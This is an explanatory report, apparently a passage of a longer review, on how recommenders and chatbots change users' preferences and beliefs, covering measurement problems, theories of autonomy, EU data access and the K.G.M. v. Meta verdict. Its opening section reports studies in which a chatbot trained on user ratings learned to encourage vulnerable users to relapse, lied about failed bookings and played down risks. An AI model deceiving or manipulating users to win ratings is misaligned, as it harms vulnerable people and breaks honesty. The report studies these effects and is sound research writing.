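Williams and colleagues showed how training a chatbot on user ratings could make it harm a few people while behaving well with everyone else. They repeatedly retrained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist about a temptation, such as returning to drugs. Most rated responsible advice highly, but 2% were "gameable" and gave higher ratings when the chatbot encouraged them to give in.

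The model learned to recognise the gameable users from details in their background and to encourage only them. Before training, it had almost never behaved this way. Mixing safety examples into the training data did little to prevent it. Filtering out harmful conversations with another model worked better, but could backfire. In another setting, a chatbot had learned to falsely tell users that a failed booking had succeeded. With the filter, it stopped lying but began to talk users out of booking.

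The therapy result is not quite user tampering, because each conversation consisted of a single reply and the model could only exploit a weakness the user already had. In a setting that comes closer, users who were unsure about doing something harmful gave better ratings later in the conversation if they went ahead and enjoyed it, and the model learned to play down the risks. Training over as many as ten steps was too unstable to increase the harmful behaviour much further.

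All these users were language models, and the researchers chose which replies they would reward. Ratings from real users have since provided some support. Sharma and colleagues examined conversations that Claude users had rated. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which users appeared to have adopted a false belief. Users who had sent messages written by Claude and regretted it gave worse ratings than average. Users can therefore penalise harm when they notice it, but may otherwise reward it.

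Anthropic's researchers also tested a preference model of the kind used to train Claude, on 360 prompts designed to elicit such replies. Selecting the replies it scored highly did not much change how common harmful ones were. Training a chatbot with this preference model would therefore neither create nor correct the problem that Williams and his co-authors simulated. Among the rated conversations, those with potential for distortion became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not tell whether new models, different users or greater openness about personal problems explained the rise.

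Developers now train models on examples generated from written principles as well as human ratings, and some let users choose between a warm and a more professional tone. But choice may not protect the people who like sycophancy most. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try their three chatbots without labels, 54.6% preferred to continue with the sycophantic one, mostly because it was easy to talk to and seemed to understand them.

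## Why is this influence hard to detect?

When people choose a sycophantic chatbot over a neutral one, researchers cannot tell from the choice whether the chatbot meets a need or exploits a weakness. Recommenders pose the same problem, because researchers can record what people click on but cannot observe what they want (U) or believe (P). Even with good measures of both, researchers would struggle to find people whom no algorithm has influenced, and to detect effects that are small or that spread from one user to another.

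### The same clicks, different users

Economists call the assumption that choices show what people want "revealed preference". A recommender that treats a click as a sign of relevance depends on this assumption. Burr and colleagues question this assumption with two examples.

According to 2017 figures from the campaign group Time Well Spent and the phone-tracking app Moment, people spent an average of 59 minutes a day on Facebook, and 64% of its users regretted their use. The apps people regretted most also tended to be the ones they used most. The figures are old, and people who install a tracking app are probably more worried about their phone use than most people are.

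The other example, *What Makes Us Click?* (Hensinger, Flaounas and Cristianini, 2012), modelled the choices of readers of the BBC and five other news outlets. The study paired top stories that had become "most popular" with top stories from the same day that had not. A model for each outlet learned to score how appealing an article was to that outlet's readers, using the words in the headline and short description. The models usually picked the more popular article in over 60% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

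The researchers then used the BBC model to score the top stories of 33 British and American outlets. Three tabloids, the *Daily Mirror*, the *Daily Mail* and *The Sun*, ranked highest, and the BBC ranked 25th.

These readers could have gone to a tabloid but went to the BBC. Burr and colleagues suggest that people may not look for tabloid-style stories but cannot resist them when they see them. Alternatively, someone may choose the BBC because it is reliable, click on its lighter stories, and regret neither choice. Hensinger and colleagues had no data on individuals, so occasional visitors may also have supplied many of the clicks. They caution that their models capture what makes people click on an article, not what makes them choose an outlet.

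*The Appeal of Politics on Online Readers* found that public-affairs content, such as politics, made articles less appealing to 12 of 14 audiences. A recommender that learned from these audiences' clicks would show less politics, even to readers who wanted to be well informed.

### A model of inconsistent preferences

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows how engagement can mislead even a platform that only wants to make its users happy. It compares such a platform to a party host who sees an empty bowl of potato chips and refills it, although the guest who ate them was hoping to stop.

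In their model, a user has two decision-making systems. An impulsive system reacts to each item and, with probability p, moves straight on to the next one. When it does not react, a forward-looking system decides whether to stay. After each item, there is a probability q that the forward-looking system still wants more. The researchers call p the "moreishness" of the content. An item that the user still wants has an average value of v, and W is the value of spending the same time elsewhere. The expected session length T and the expected net value S are:

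T = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

S = (v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p)

The first term of T is the number of items the user wants, and the second is the number they watch after they would rather have left. Suppose that v is 2 and W is 1, so each wanted video brings a net gain of 1 and each unwanted one a net loss of 1. Ana and Ben then have equally long sessions on average:

| | Ana (q = 0.9, p = 0.5) | Ben (q = 0.83, p = 0.83) |
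|---|---|---|
| Videos wanted | 10 | 6 |
| Extra videos watched | 1 | 5 |
| Session length | 11 | 11 |
| Net value of the session | 9 | 1 |

A platform that measures only session length would rate Ana and Ben as equally satisfied. If it made its videos more moreish, Ben's sessions would become longer and less valuable to him. Once he expected to watch more than six extra videos, visiting would do him more harm than good, and he would stop opening the site. Engagement can therefore rise steadily until a user suddenly quits.

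Ben quits at that point only because the model assumes he can predict his own weakness. Someone who underestimates it, as participants in the 2020 phone experiment did, might keep coming back even though it leaves them worse off. The model also treats the forward-looking system's preferences as the real ones, which is a value judgement that the data can't establish.

Burr and colleagues discuss a possible remedy called inverse reward design, in which an agent treats its estimate of what people want as uncertain and acts cautiously in unfamiliar situations. They question whether this uncertainty is enough, because the agent still learns from behaviour that mixes deliberate choices with impulses. Kleinberg and his co-authors suggest that platforms combine behavioural data with other information, even a small amount. For example, a survey could ask Ana and Ben how many videos they had wanted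 to watch.

Such a survey could still miss a second-order effect. If months of watching had changed Ben's U, he might want all 11 videos and report no regret. To detect that change, researchers would need to know what he wanted before he started.

### The missing baseline

People's tastes and opinions change even without a recommender. A teenager who joins a video site at 13 will like different things at 16 anyway, and an election campaign can change opinions in a few weeks. A before-and-after comparison mixes these changes with the algorithm's effect. Researchers can separate them by using a randomised control group, because its members also get older and live through the same campaign.

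Randomisation does not undo earlier exposure, however. Most social media users have had ranked feeds for years, so researchers often have to test the algorithm by switching it off. Suppose an algorithm moves people 4 points on a 100-point scale of opinion within a few weeks, and the change is permanent. On average, people who have never used it are at 50 and everyone else is at 54:

| Experiment | Treatment group | Control group | Measured effect |
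|---|---|---|---|
| Switch the algorithm on for people who have never used it | 54 | 50 | 4 |
| Switch it off for people who have used it for years | 54 | 54 | 0 |

The second result is zero even though the algorithm has moved everyone in the experiment by 4 points. It correctly shows that switching the algorithm off has no effect, but not that the algorithm never had one. The experiment on X found a similar asymmetry.

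Experiments that switch an algorithm off are worst at detecting the most persistent effects, because they measure only the part of an effect that fades during the experiment. If half of the effect disappears in time h (its half-life), an experiment of length t detects a share 1 − 2^(−t/h) of the original effect. A three-month experiment would measure almost the full 4 points if the half-life were two weeks, but only 0.6 points if it were a year.

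One solution is to give a random group of new accounts an unranked feed from the start. But new users of an established platform are often young, so the results might not apply to adults. Many will also have used other platforms, and their friends may have been using this one for years. Simulated baselines avoid these problems but depend on assumptions about how people would have changed.

### How many people does a study need?

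A standard formula gives the number of people that a simple comparison needs in each group:

n = 2 (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here d is the size of the effect in standard deviations. The value 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size. Because the formula squares d, an effect half as large requires four times as many people:

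| Effect, in standard deviations | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | 392 |
| 0.12 | about 1,090 |
| 0.02 | 39,200 |

A study with 1,090 people in each group would therefore usually miss an effect of 0.02, so a null result would be weak evidence that no such effect exists. An effect that fades slowly is even harder to detect by switching the algorithm off. If the 4-point effect above equals 0.2 standard deviations, a study that switches the algorithm on needs 392 people per group to detect it. If that effect has a half-life of a year, a study that switches the algorithm off needs about 15,500 people per group to detect how much it fades in three months.

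Researchers can reduce the required sample by surveying people at the start as well as the end. If the two sets of answers correlate at 0.8, adjusting for the first set cuts the sample by 64%, from 39,200 to about 14,100 per group. But a study that loses half of its participants to dropout has to recruit twice as many.

Even a shift as small as 0.02 standard deviations could decide a very close referendum. If opinions follow a bell curve and the public is evenly split, it would move about 0.8% of people from one side to the other.

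A small average can also hide a large effect on a few people. If a feed changed 2% of its users by one standard deviation and left the rest unchanged, the average effect would again be 0.02 standard deviations. This matters particularly for addiction, which probably affects a small minority. Researchers could detect such an effect with a much smaller sample if they knew in advance who was vulnerable, but often they do not.

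### Do small effects accumulate?

Suppose that each month of exposure moves a person by 0.02 standard deviations, and that a share r of the accumulated effect survives into the next month. After n months the total effect is 0.02 × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r), or simply 0.02 × n if nothing fades:

| Share surviving each month | After 1 month | After 6 months | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
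| 90% | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| 100% | 0.02 | 0.12 | 1.20 |

A one-month experiment would give the same result in all three cases, although the effects after five years differ by a factor of 30.

The influence could plausibly grow or fade over time. Habits can build on earlier use, and an account that someone follows keeps supplying posts. But people also forget what they read and hear other views offline, and the hundredth angry post may affect them less than the first. We therefore can't estimate a five-year effect by multiplying a one-month effect by 60, or assume that a small effect will stay small.

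To find out, researchers would have to measure people several times during the exposure and again long afterwards. Short experiments, such as the week-long one with hostile posts on X, rarely do this.

### Effects on the whole network

Most experiments assign individual users to different feeds and compare the groups. This works best if one person's feed does not affect anyone else, but people on a social network talk to one another. If the algorithm makes Ana more hostile and she passes some of that on to a friend in the control group, the difference between the groups shrinks and the experiment underestimates the effect.

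Ranking may also change what people write, for example by giving politicians a reason to attack their opponents more often. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that such incentives gradually change the supply of posts for everyone. He concludes that the risks to the information environment could be serious even though findings on short-term persuasion are mixed.

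Suppose 5% of posts would be hostile if the platform had never ranked by engagement. Because hostile posts do well under the ranking, people write more of them, and their share rises to 10%. A chronological feed then contains 10% hostile posts, while the algorithmic feed, which favours them, contains 13%. An experiment that compares the two feeds will find a difference of 3 percentage points, although the ranking has raised exposure in the algorithmic feed by 8 points.

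Clementson's argument explains how individual experiments could miss a large effect, but it does not show that they have.

A trial that changes the ranking for whole communities could test this, but it needs more people than a trial that assigns individuals, because members of a community tend to resemble one another. With m people in each community, the required sample grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ is the share of the variation in attitudes that lies between communities. If m is 1,000 and ρ is 0.01, the factor is about 11, and detecting an effect of 0.02 would take about 431,000 people per group.

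Even an experiment that gave a few hundred communities a new ranking might not capture the full effect on the supply of content, because a national politician writes for the whole country and has little reason to change style for those communities.

### What each method can detect

Researchers have several ways to study a ranking algorithm, and each misses something different:

| Method | What it can detect | What it misses |
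|---|---|---|
| Platform experiment | Small causal effects on behaviour, and on attitudes if researchers add surveys | Effects of earlier exposure, and network effects unless whole communities change together |
| Browser extension | Causal effects of reordering or removing posts, without the platform's cooperation | Use of phone apps, and effects too small for a sample of volunteers |
| Test accounts | What the algorithm recommends to an account with a given history | Any change in a real person |
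| Donated data | What real people did over several years | Causes, because nobody assigned the exposure at random |
| Long-term holdout group | Whether effects accumulate or fade over months or years | Effects on the supply of posts, which the holdout group shares with everyone else |

Researchers can give two test accounts, which are programs that imitate users, identical histories except for one click and see how the recommendations diverge. This is good evidence of how the agent responds to a user's behaviour, but it can't show how the recommendations change the user, because a program has no wants or beliefs.

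Donated data come from users who download their records from a platform and give them to researchers. If the records begin when an account was new, researchers can see whether the account's use narrowed or grew, but not how the same person would have developed without the recommender. People who volunteer their records may also be unusual.

To create a holdout group, a company keeps a small random share of users on an older system, or without a particular feature, while everyone else gets the new version. This is the best way to measure slow effects, especially if the group consists of new accounts. Companies have the users and the software to do this, but they also need to survey people, because they can't tell users like Ana from users like Ben by comparing only time spent.

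### Access to platform data in the EU

Outside researchers have lost some of their main sources of data. In *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, Boutopoulou (2026) reports that X withdrew its free data service for academics in 2023 and that Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for tracking public posts, in 2024. Platforms are now introducing new protections for teenagers, and she asks who will be able to check independently whether these work.

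The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives researchers a legal route to such data. Its strictest rules apply to online platforms and search engines that reach at least 10% of the EU population each month, or about 45 million people. The European Commission has designated about 25 of these services. The Commission added ChatGPT, Roblox and Reddit in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

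Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers two kinds of access to platform data. For publicly accessible data, such as public posts, they apply directly to the platform under Article 40(12). For non-public data, Article 40(4) requires approval from the regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base, which for most large platforms is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán.

Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* lists seven requirements for researchers who want access to non-public data. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure, and publish their results free of charge. They must also show that they need the data they request, and that their project will help people understand systemic risks in the EU or ways to reduce them. Systemic risks include harm to elections and to minors.

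In *If at first you don't succeed* (2026), the law professor Catalina Goanta and the computer scientist Anda Iamnitchi describe their team's attempt to get data for a study of paid political content on TikTok around Romania's 2024 presidential election. The team applied on 28 October 2025, the day the application portal opened, and asked for data such as reports of harmful content and TikTok's internal moderation guidelines. The Irish regulator rejected the application on 19 February 2026 because it failed five of the seven requirements. The applicants worked full-time at universities, but they had not proved this to the regulator because their documents were not in English or Irish.

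Goanta and Iamnitchi accept much of the blame. They had treated the application like a request for research funding, when it was a legal procedure that required help from their universities' lawyers and data protection officers. They also think strict safeguards are appropriate for such sensitive data, but they warn that researchers may be unable to share it outside the team, which would make it hard for reviewers to check the findings.

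Regulators had received 49 applications from researchers for access to platform data by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). They had approved none by mid-September, according to a talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS, which Bruns (2026) reports in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*. A study that compares platforms needs a separate application for each one. Platforms must publish catalogues of the data they hold, but Weller considers these superficial so far, so applicants have to guess what exists. The EU's detailed rules, published on EUR-Lex, do allow researchers to request data that the catalogues leave out.

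Public data is easier to get, but access is uneven. Bruns reports that X rejects about three quarters of applications, while TikTok has approved about three quarters. The Commission has fined X, partly over its treatment of researchers. Tech Policy Press' *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* explains that the Commission's decision bars platforms from refusing access to public data solely because a researcher has no institutional affiliation. The Commission also found that X's fees unlawfully restricted research.

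Neither route allows researchers to assign people to different feeds, so most of the data would show what users saw and did without showing what caused it. Researchers have asked for the records of experiments that platforms have already run on their own users. These would be the most useful exception, because they could provide randomised comparisons large enough to detect very small effects on behaviour. Researchers would still need another way to measure what those users wanted and believed.

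## When is a changed preference or belief a harm?

Even if researchers could measure exactly what a user wanted before and after using a recommender, they would still have to decide whether the change had harmed the user. They could reach opposite answers depending on whether they judged the change by the user's old preferences or the new ones.

Ana's taste for prank clips is an example. Over some months, a clip's expected utility for her rose from 2.6 to 4.4, while a cooking lesson's stayed at 3.6. Suppose she then watches a clip on each of 100 evenings, when with her old tastes she would have watched a lesson:

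| | 100 lessons | 100 prank clips | Effect of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| By Ana's old preferences | 360 | 260 | −100 |
| By Ana's new preferences | 360 | 440 | +80 |

More data about those evenings would not remove the disagreement, because both rows describe the same evenings.

### The earlier self or the later self?

Ana's original preferences have one clear advantage as a standard: the site had not yet influenced them. But this standard also counts against changes that people are glad of. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, imagines someone who enjoys seeing friends and volunteering, and does not want a child. If this person adopted one, they would come to love the child and prefer being a parent. The adoption would still be a mistake by their earlier preferences, however happy the family became.

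The later self knows what the new life is like and has to live it. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised nudging, proposed a test along these lines: a nudge is acceptable if the people it influenced are happy with the result and the method once they know about it. Pettigrew offers a counterexample. A government uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail to push a reluctant person into adopting a child. When the new parent finds out, they are grateful, because they now love the child. The nudge passes the test, yet it seems incompatible with autonomy, a person's ability to direct their own life.

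Software could produce approval in the same way. In an example from Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper, Alice asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for junk food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction may instead learn to soothe her worries about her health, so that she eats badly but feels content.

How long a new preference lasts can help us decide whether to judge by it or by the old one. Pettigrew describes wanting to spend five minutes on social media at 1 p.m., wanting thirty once logged on, and thinking again by 1.31 p.m. that five would have been best. Most people favour the earlier preference here because the person soon returns to it. Likewise, if Ana's taste for prank clips disappeared during a week's holiday, her old preferences would be the better guide. If it lasted for years without regret, it would still be unclear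 which preferences to judge by.

### Giving every self some weight

Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, proposes that people whose preferences may change should treat their past, present and future selves as a group and choose by a weighted average of the selves' utility functions. The blog post *Choosing for Changing Selves I* argues that future selves should count because they have to live with the decision, and past selves because they may have made sacrifices that put the present self where it is.

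With equal weights, Ana's 100 evenings of prank clips are worth (260 + 440) / 2 = 350, slightly less than the 360 for lessons. The clips are worth more than the lessons if her later preferences have a weight above about 0.56. The verdict therefore depends on the weights, and it is hard to say what they should be.

The method has a worse problem when an agent profits from the change, because changing the user more thoroughly can make the change look better. Suppose the site had gone further, until Ana valued an amusing clip at 7. The clip's expected utility would be 6.2, and 100 clips would be worth 620 by her new preferences. The average would rise to 440, well above 360. The average also assumes that a unit of utility means the same before and after the change, which Carroll and colleagues note is disputed.

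### Eight objectives for a system that changes its users

Carroll and colleagues turn the puzzle into a design problem. In their model, each state of mind that a user could reach has its own reward function. That function assigns a value to every action the system could take, including actions it takes while the user is in a different state of mind. They call a situation "normatively ambiguous" if no policy is best by all of these reward functions. The designers then have to choose which preferences count. The paper's eight objectives make this choice in different ways:

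| Preferences that the system tries to satisfy | Main cost |
|---|---|
| The user's preferences at each moment | Can reward the system for making the user easier to satisfy |
| The user's final preferences | Ignores all earlier objections |
| The user's initial preferences | Can lock in views that the user would have outgrown |
| Those the user would have had without the system | Gives up on helping the user improve on that course |
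| Current ones, but only through behaviour that does not alter how they develop | Often allows little except doing nothing |
| Current ones, looking only one step ahead | Can still favour clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
| One set that the designers consider correct | Requires the designers to know which set is correct |
| All possible sets, with a result at least as good as doing nothing by each | Often allows only doing nothing |

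A system that sticks to the user's initial preferences can still change the user. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet, but he would hate the life. A system that served his initial preferences would talk him into becoming a poet and keep him at it, however miserable he was.

In one of the paper's examples, Diana is lying on the sofa scrolling through her phone and does not want her AI personal trainer to nudge her to exercise. Once she has exercised, she feels energetic and wants it to nudge her in future, even when she is tired. Her rewards are numerically identical to those of Bob, whom a recommender can turn into a conspiracy theorist. Many people would approve of nudging Diana and object to converting Bob, although Carroll and colleagues point out that nudging Diana could be paternalistic. A formula that uses only the rewards and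 the effects of each action gives the same result in both cases, so any difference between them must come from something the model leaves out.

### Wanting to want something

One possible standard is what Bob and Diana want to be like. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, such as an addict's desire for a drug, from second-order desires, such as the addict's desire to be free of that craving. (These are unrelated to second-order effects.) *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2025) uses this idea to explain authenticity, arguing that people are more authentic when they act on desires they endorse. Diana may well wish she liked exercise, whereas Bob would be appalled at the thought of becoming a conspiracy theorist.

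Brown argues that recommenders frustrate second-order desires because they rely on behaviour that reveals little about those desires. But Brown also thinks recommendations can help people understand themselves. A lawyer who keeps getting videos about painting might start to wonder whether she chose the right career. She needs to know why the system chose the videos, or she may draw the wrong conclusion about herself.

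Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, want recommenders to learn users' meta-preferences directly, meaning their preferences about which preferences to have or how those may change. A guilty pleasure, such as a film someone enjoys but wishes they didn't, conflicts with a meta-preference. One of the two authors dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them. A recommender that gradually gave him a taste for mushroom dishes would change his preferences as he wishes, while one that kept him away from them would maintain a preference he wants to lose. Ashton and Franklin therefore criticise remedies that penalise or remove influence regardless of whether the user welcomes it.

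They suggest that a recommender could ask for consent before showing something likely to change a user's preferences, much as film classifications warn viewers about content. This suits a single powerful film better than a feed. No single prank clip changes Ana much, so a warning before each one would be pointless. It would make more sense to ask her every few months which interests she wants to develop and which she wants to lose.

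Meta-preferences, or preferences about which preferences to have, could change too. Ashton and Franklin consider them relatively stable. For example, a nearby fast-food restaurant may change what people want for lunch, but not their wish to be healthy. They acknowledge that a recommender could set out to change meta-preferences and so make its influence appear legitimate, and they don't know how easy this would be. Pettigrew is more pessimistic, because preferences and meta-preferences often change together. Someone who becomes a parent may come to prefer family life and also be glad to have that preference. Choosing between the old and new meta-preferences then raises the same problem as choosing between the old and new preferences. Meta-preferences therefore seem most useful for judging temptations and guilty pleasures, where they conflict with preferences, and least useful for judging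 slow and thorough changes.

### How the preference came about

Another approach is to look at how a preference formed. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster examined adaptive preferences, which people form by unconsciously ceasing to want what they cannot have. The title refers to the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster distinguished adaptive preferences from those people form by deliberately learning to be content with what is available, which can be a sensible choice.

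A feed could produce adaptive preferences by narrowing what a user sees. Suppose the site stops showing Ana cooking lessons because she rarely clicks on them, and she concludes that she never much liked cooking. One could test this by bringing the lessons back. If her interest returned, she had probably adapted to their absence. If she knew both cooking lessons and prank clips well and still preferred the clips, her preference would look more like the result of experience. But the test can't rule out a strong habit, which might also survive the lessons' return.

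Families and friends shape nearly everything people like, so an outside cause alone does not discredit a preference. Many accounts of autonomy therefore depend on whether a person would endorse the preference on reflection. Pettigrew asks when they must endorse it. A contented addict counts as autonomous if people only have to endorse a preference while they have it, but the adoptive parent does not count as autonomous if they have to endorse it beforehand.

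Ana's endorsement would be more convincing if she gave it after some time away from the site, knowing how it selects videos and having tried the alternatives. These conditions would expose many temporary or uninformed preferences, but not every case of illegitimate influence, because the parent in Pettigrew's example could know exactly what the government did and still be grateful.

### Manipulation without a manipulator

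Saying that Ana was manipulated would normally imply that somebody manipulated her. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing a person's decisions by exploiting their weaknesses. In their view, the basic harm is to how people decide, because they act for reasons they can't recognise as their own. Even tricking someone into eating better does this harm, although the benefit may sometimes justify it.

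If the site's engineers rewarded clicks and nobody set out to change Ana's tastes, the change does not meet this definition. *Rethinking Manipulation* notes that Sean Parker, Facebook's former president, said the company knew it was exploiting a weakness in human psychology, but it calls the link between such an intention and the influence on any individual tenuous. It proposes looking instead at a recommender's function, which may be to keep users engaged.

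*Can Machines Manipulate Us?* goes further and calls the algorithm itself the manipulator, whatever its engineers intended. *Algorithmic transparency and manipulation* (Klenk, 2023) defends an "indifference view", on which influence is manipulative if the influencer cares whether it works but not whether it helps the other person see good reasons. A recommender trained only on clicks fits this description well. It would still fit if users knew about the influence, and Ashton and Franklin agree that manipulation need not be hidden.

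*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) separates incentives, intent, covertness and harm, which people tend to combine. Researchers can investigate incentives without deciding whether software has intentions. The simulated recommender that showed right-wing posts to left-wing users had an incentive to change those users and learned to do so.

However, an incentive to change users is not enough to show manipulation. A cooking site gains when a visitor becomes a keen cook, and the visitor may be delighted. Harm also doesn't require intent, because a habit that Ana wishes she could break is bad for her whether or not anyone planned it. Incentives are more useful for deciding which systems to investigate, and intentions for deciding how much to blame the people who built them, but neither determines whether users were harmed.

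*Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, argues that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so researchers also have to test whether manipulative technology reduces autonomy.

### Changed beliefs

Beliefs are easier to judge than tastes because we can compare them with the facts. Exactly half of the residents in Ana's town supported the car-free centre, but three one-sided feeds raised her estimate of that support to 83%. Her estimate is wrong whether we judge by her preferences from before or after she saw the feeds.

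We can calculate how much such a mistake harms her by her own standards. Suppose Ana supports the plan and could speak at a public hearing. Going lowers her utility by 2 units, and speaking raises it by 10 if the decision is still open. Because she overestimates the plan's support, she thinks the probability that the decision is still open is 0.1. She therefore calculates the expected utility of going as 0.1 × 10 − 2 = −1 and stays at home. If the correct probability is 0.6, the expected utility of going was 0.6 × 10 − 2 = 4. Her false belief made her lose 4 units of expected utility, although her preferences never changed.

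Carroll and colleagues mention that designers of AI systems could apply a similar standard by evaluating outcomes as users would if their beliefs were correct, so that a system gains nothing by deceiving people. Carroll and colleagues caution that beliefs and preferences are very hard to separate in practice.

How people respond to new evidence matters as well as whether their beliefs are true, because they can be right by luck or wrong despite good evidence. If Ana learned how the feed had selected its posts and returned to an estimate near 50%, the feed would have misled her but left her judgement intact. The damage would be more serious if she dismissed the explanation.

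The standard also helps explain why Bob's case seems worse than Diana's. Bob's new preferences depend on false claims, whereas Diana need not be wrong about anything. If the conspiracy were real, the videos would have taught Bob something important, even though he had not wanted to watch them.

Political opinions combine beliefs with values. In the experiment on X, people who switched the algorithm on gave higher priority to immigration and crime. Facts alone can't determine how much a person should care about either, so a shift in a conservative direction is not in itself a harm. But researchers could check whether these people had also become less accurate about how many immigrants arrive or how common crime is. Dislike of the other party can't be true or false either, but it is often based on beliefs about what that party's supporters think. Researchers can compare those beliefs with what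 the supporters say in surveys.

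## How do courts and regulators treat harm that no single act caused?

If Ana wanted to sue the video site over the evenings she loses to prank clips, she would have trouble saying what it did wrong. A negligence claim usually needs an act, a fault and a cause. Each clip was honest and welcome, and her habit would be much the same if the site had left out any one of them.

American lawyers avoid this problem by suing over a platform's design. A company's decision to make videos play automatically is a single act that affects every later session. The company is at fault if it knew or should have known that the design was dangerous but didn't take reasonable precautions.

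### Section 230 and the First Amendment

Suing over design also helps plaintiffs avoid Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law that protects platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post. Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta* lists three conditions for this protection. The defendant must provide or use an interactive computer service, the claim must treat the defendant as the publisher or speaker of information, and someone else must have supplied that information. A teenager who sued Instagram because other people's posts about dieting had made her ill would probably lose.

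The First Amendment, which protects free speech, is another obstacle. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the amendment protects platforms to the extent that they create "expressive products". Meta argues that choosing how to organise and present posts is expression of this kind.

### K.G.M. v. Meta and YouTube

A 20-year-old woman known as K.G.M., or Kaley, brought the first of these cases to reach a jury. She sued for negligence and failure to warn, saying that using social media from an early age had addicted her and worsened her depression and suicidal thoughts. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial, leaving Meta and Google as defendants. The features at issue included infinite scroll on Instagram and autoplay on YouTube.

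In the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Minute Order* (2025), Judge Carolyn Kuhl explained why the case should go to trial. Kaley had testified that she chose Instagram over Facebook because she liked Instagram's content. Kuhl accepted that this might matter, but pointed to evidence that the way Instagram interacted with Kaley "over time" had contributed to her injury. This reasoning comes close to the idea of a second-order effect, because it separates why someone starts using a platform from what continued use does to them.

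The experts disagreed about the cause of Kaley's problems. Dr Bagot, who testified for Kaley, called YouTube a "machete" that had cleared a path for other addictions (California Insider, *Social Media Is Changing Children's Brains, Expert Testifies in Trial*). Sonia Krishna, a psychiatrist called by the defence, blamed genetics and outside stress (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Genetics, Family History Behind Plaintiff's Mental Health Struggles, Not Social Media*). The defence also argued that Kaley had used the platforms to cope and would probably have had the same problems without them.

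Kaley's own therapist had no opinion on whether Instagram was the cause, and testified that social media addiction is not a recognised diagnosis (Daily Journal, *Therapist says social media addiction not recognized diagnosis*, 2026). Google's lawyer said that Kaley had watched YouTube for an average of only 29 minutes a day over the previous five years. That average leaves out most of her childhood, since she was about 15 when the five years began.

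Statistics about groups could not have settled the matter. A civil claim must be more likely true than not. Some American courts therefore look for a risk factor that at least doubles the rate of a harm, because such a factor accounts for at least half of the cases among exposed people. In the study by Xiao and colleagues, children with increasing addictive use of social media had 2.14 times the risk of suicidal behaviour. If the link were entirely causal, that use would account for 53% of their cases (1 − 1/2.14). At the lower end of the confidence interval, 1.61, the share would be 38%. But the study measured addictive use, not exposure to autoplay or infinite scroll.

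Jurors had to decide whether each company's negligence was a "substantial factor" in harming Kaley, which does not mean the only cause (Thomson Reuters, 2026). Her lawyer, Mark Lanier, showed them a cupcake and said it contained very little baking soda but would not have risen without it (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026, *Lawyers deliver closing arguments in landmark social media addiction trial*). Meta said the jury had to decide whether Kaley's struggles would have existed without Instagram. But a platform can worsen an existing problem, and Kuhl had ruled that this possibility was a question for the jury.

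On 25 March 2026 the jury found both companies negligent. The Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form — Meta* (2026) records that Meta knew or should have known that Instagram was dangerous for minors, and that it failed to warn them adequately. The jury awarded $3 million in compensatory damages and $3 million in punitive damages. Meta was liable for $4.2 million and Google for $1.8 million, according to Reuters' *Meta asks California judge to throw out landmark social media addiction verdict* (2026).

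On 9 June, Kuhl refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. She wrote that there was substantial evidence that Instagram's design had harmed Kaley "regardless of any of the content found on that platform", according to Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026). Google and Meta have both appealed, Scientific American (2026) reports.

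A second Los Angeles trial, involving two other teenagers, ended during jury selection. Meta settled with both plaintiffs, and Snap, the last defendant, announced its own settlements on 2 November (Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*). K.G.M. is therefore still the only Los Angeles test case to have reached a verdict.

### Can design be separated from content?

Critics of the verdict doubt that a platform's design can cause harm independently of its content. In Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026), Mike Masnick imagines an Instagram with the same scrolling, recommendations and notifications, where every post is a video of paint drying. He argues that nobody would become addicted to it, so the harm must come from the content.

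The highest court in Massachusetts rejected a similar argument from Meta in April 2026. It held that Section 230 did not block the state's claim, because the claim was "indifferent as to the content published". Law professor Eric Goldman objects in *With Opinions Like This, Congress Doesn’t Need to Repeal Section 230* (Technology & Marketing Law Blog, 2026) that deciding how to present a post is part of publishing it, as when a newspaper editor chooses what goes on the front page.

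Masnick's example shows that the features need appealing content to do harm, but the features may still be part of the cause. One could test this by keeping the same posts and removing the infinite scroll. If people then used the app less compulsively, design and content would both be causes.

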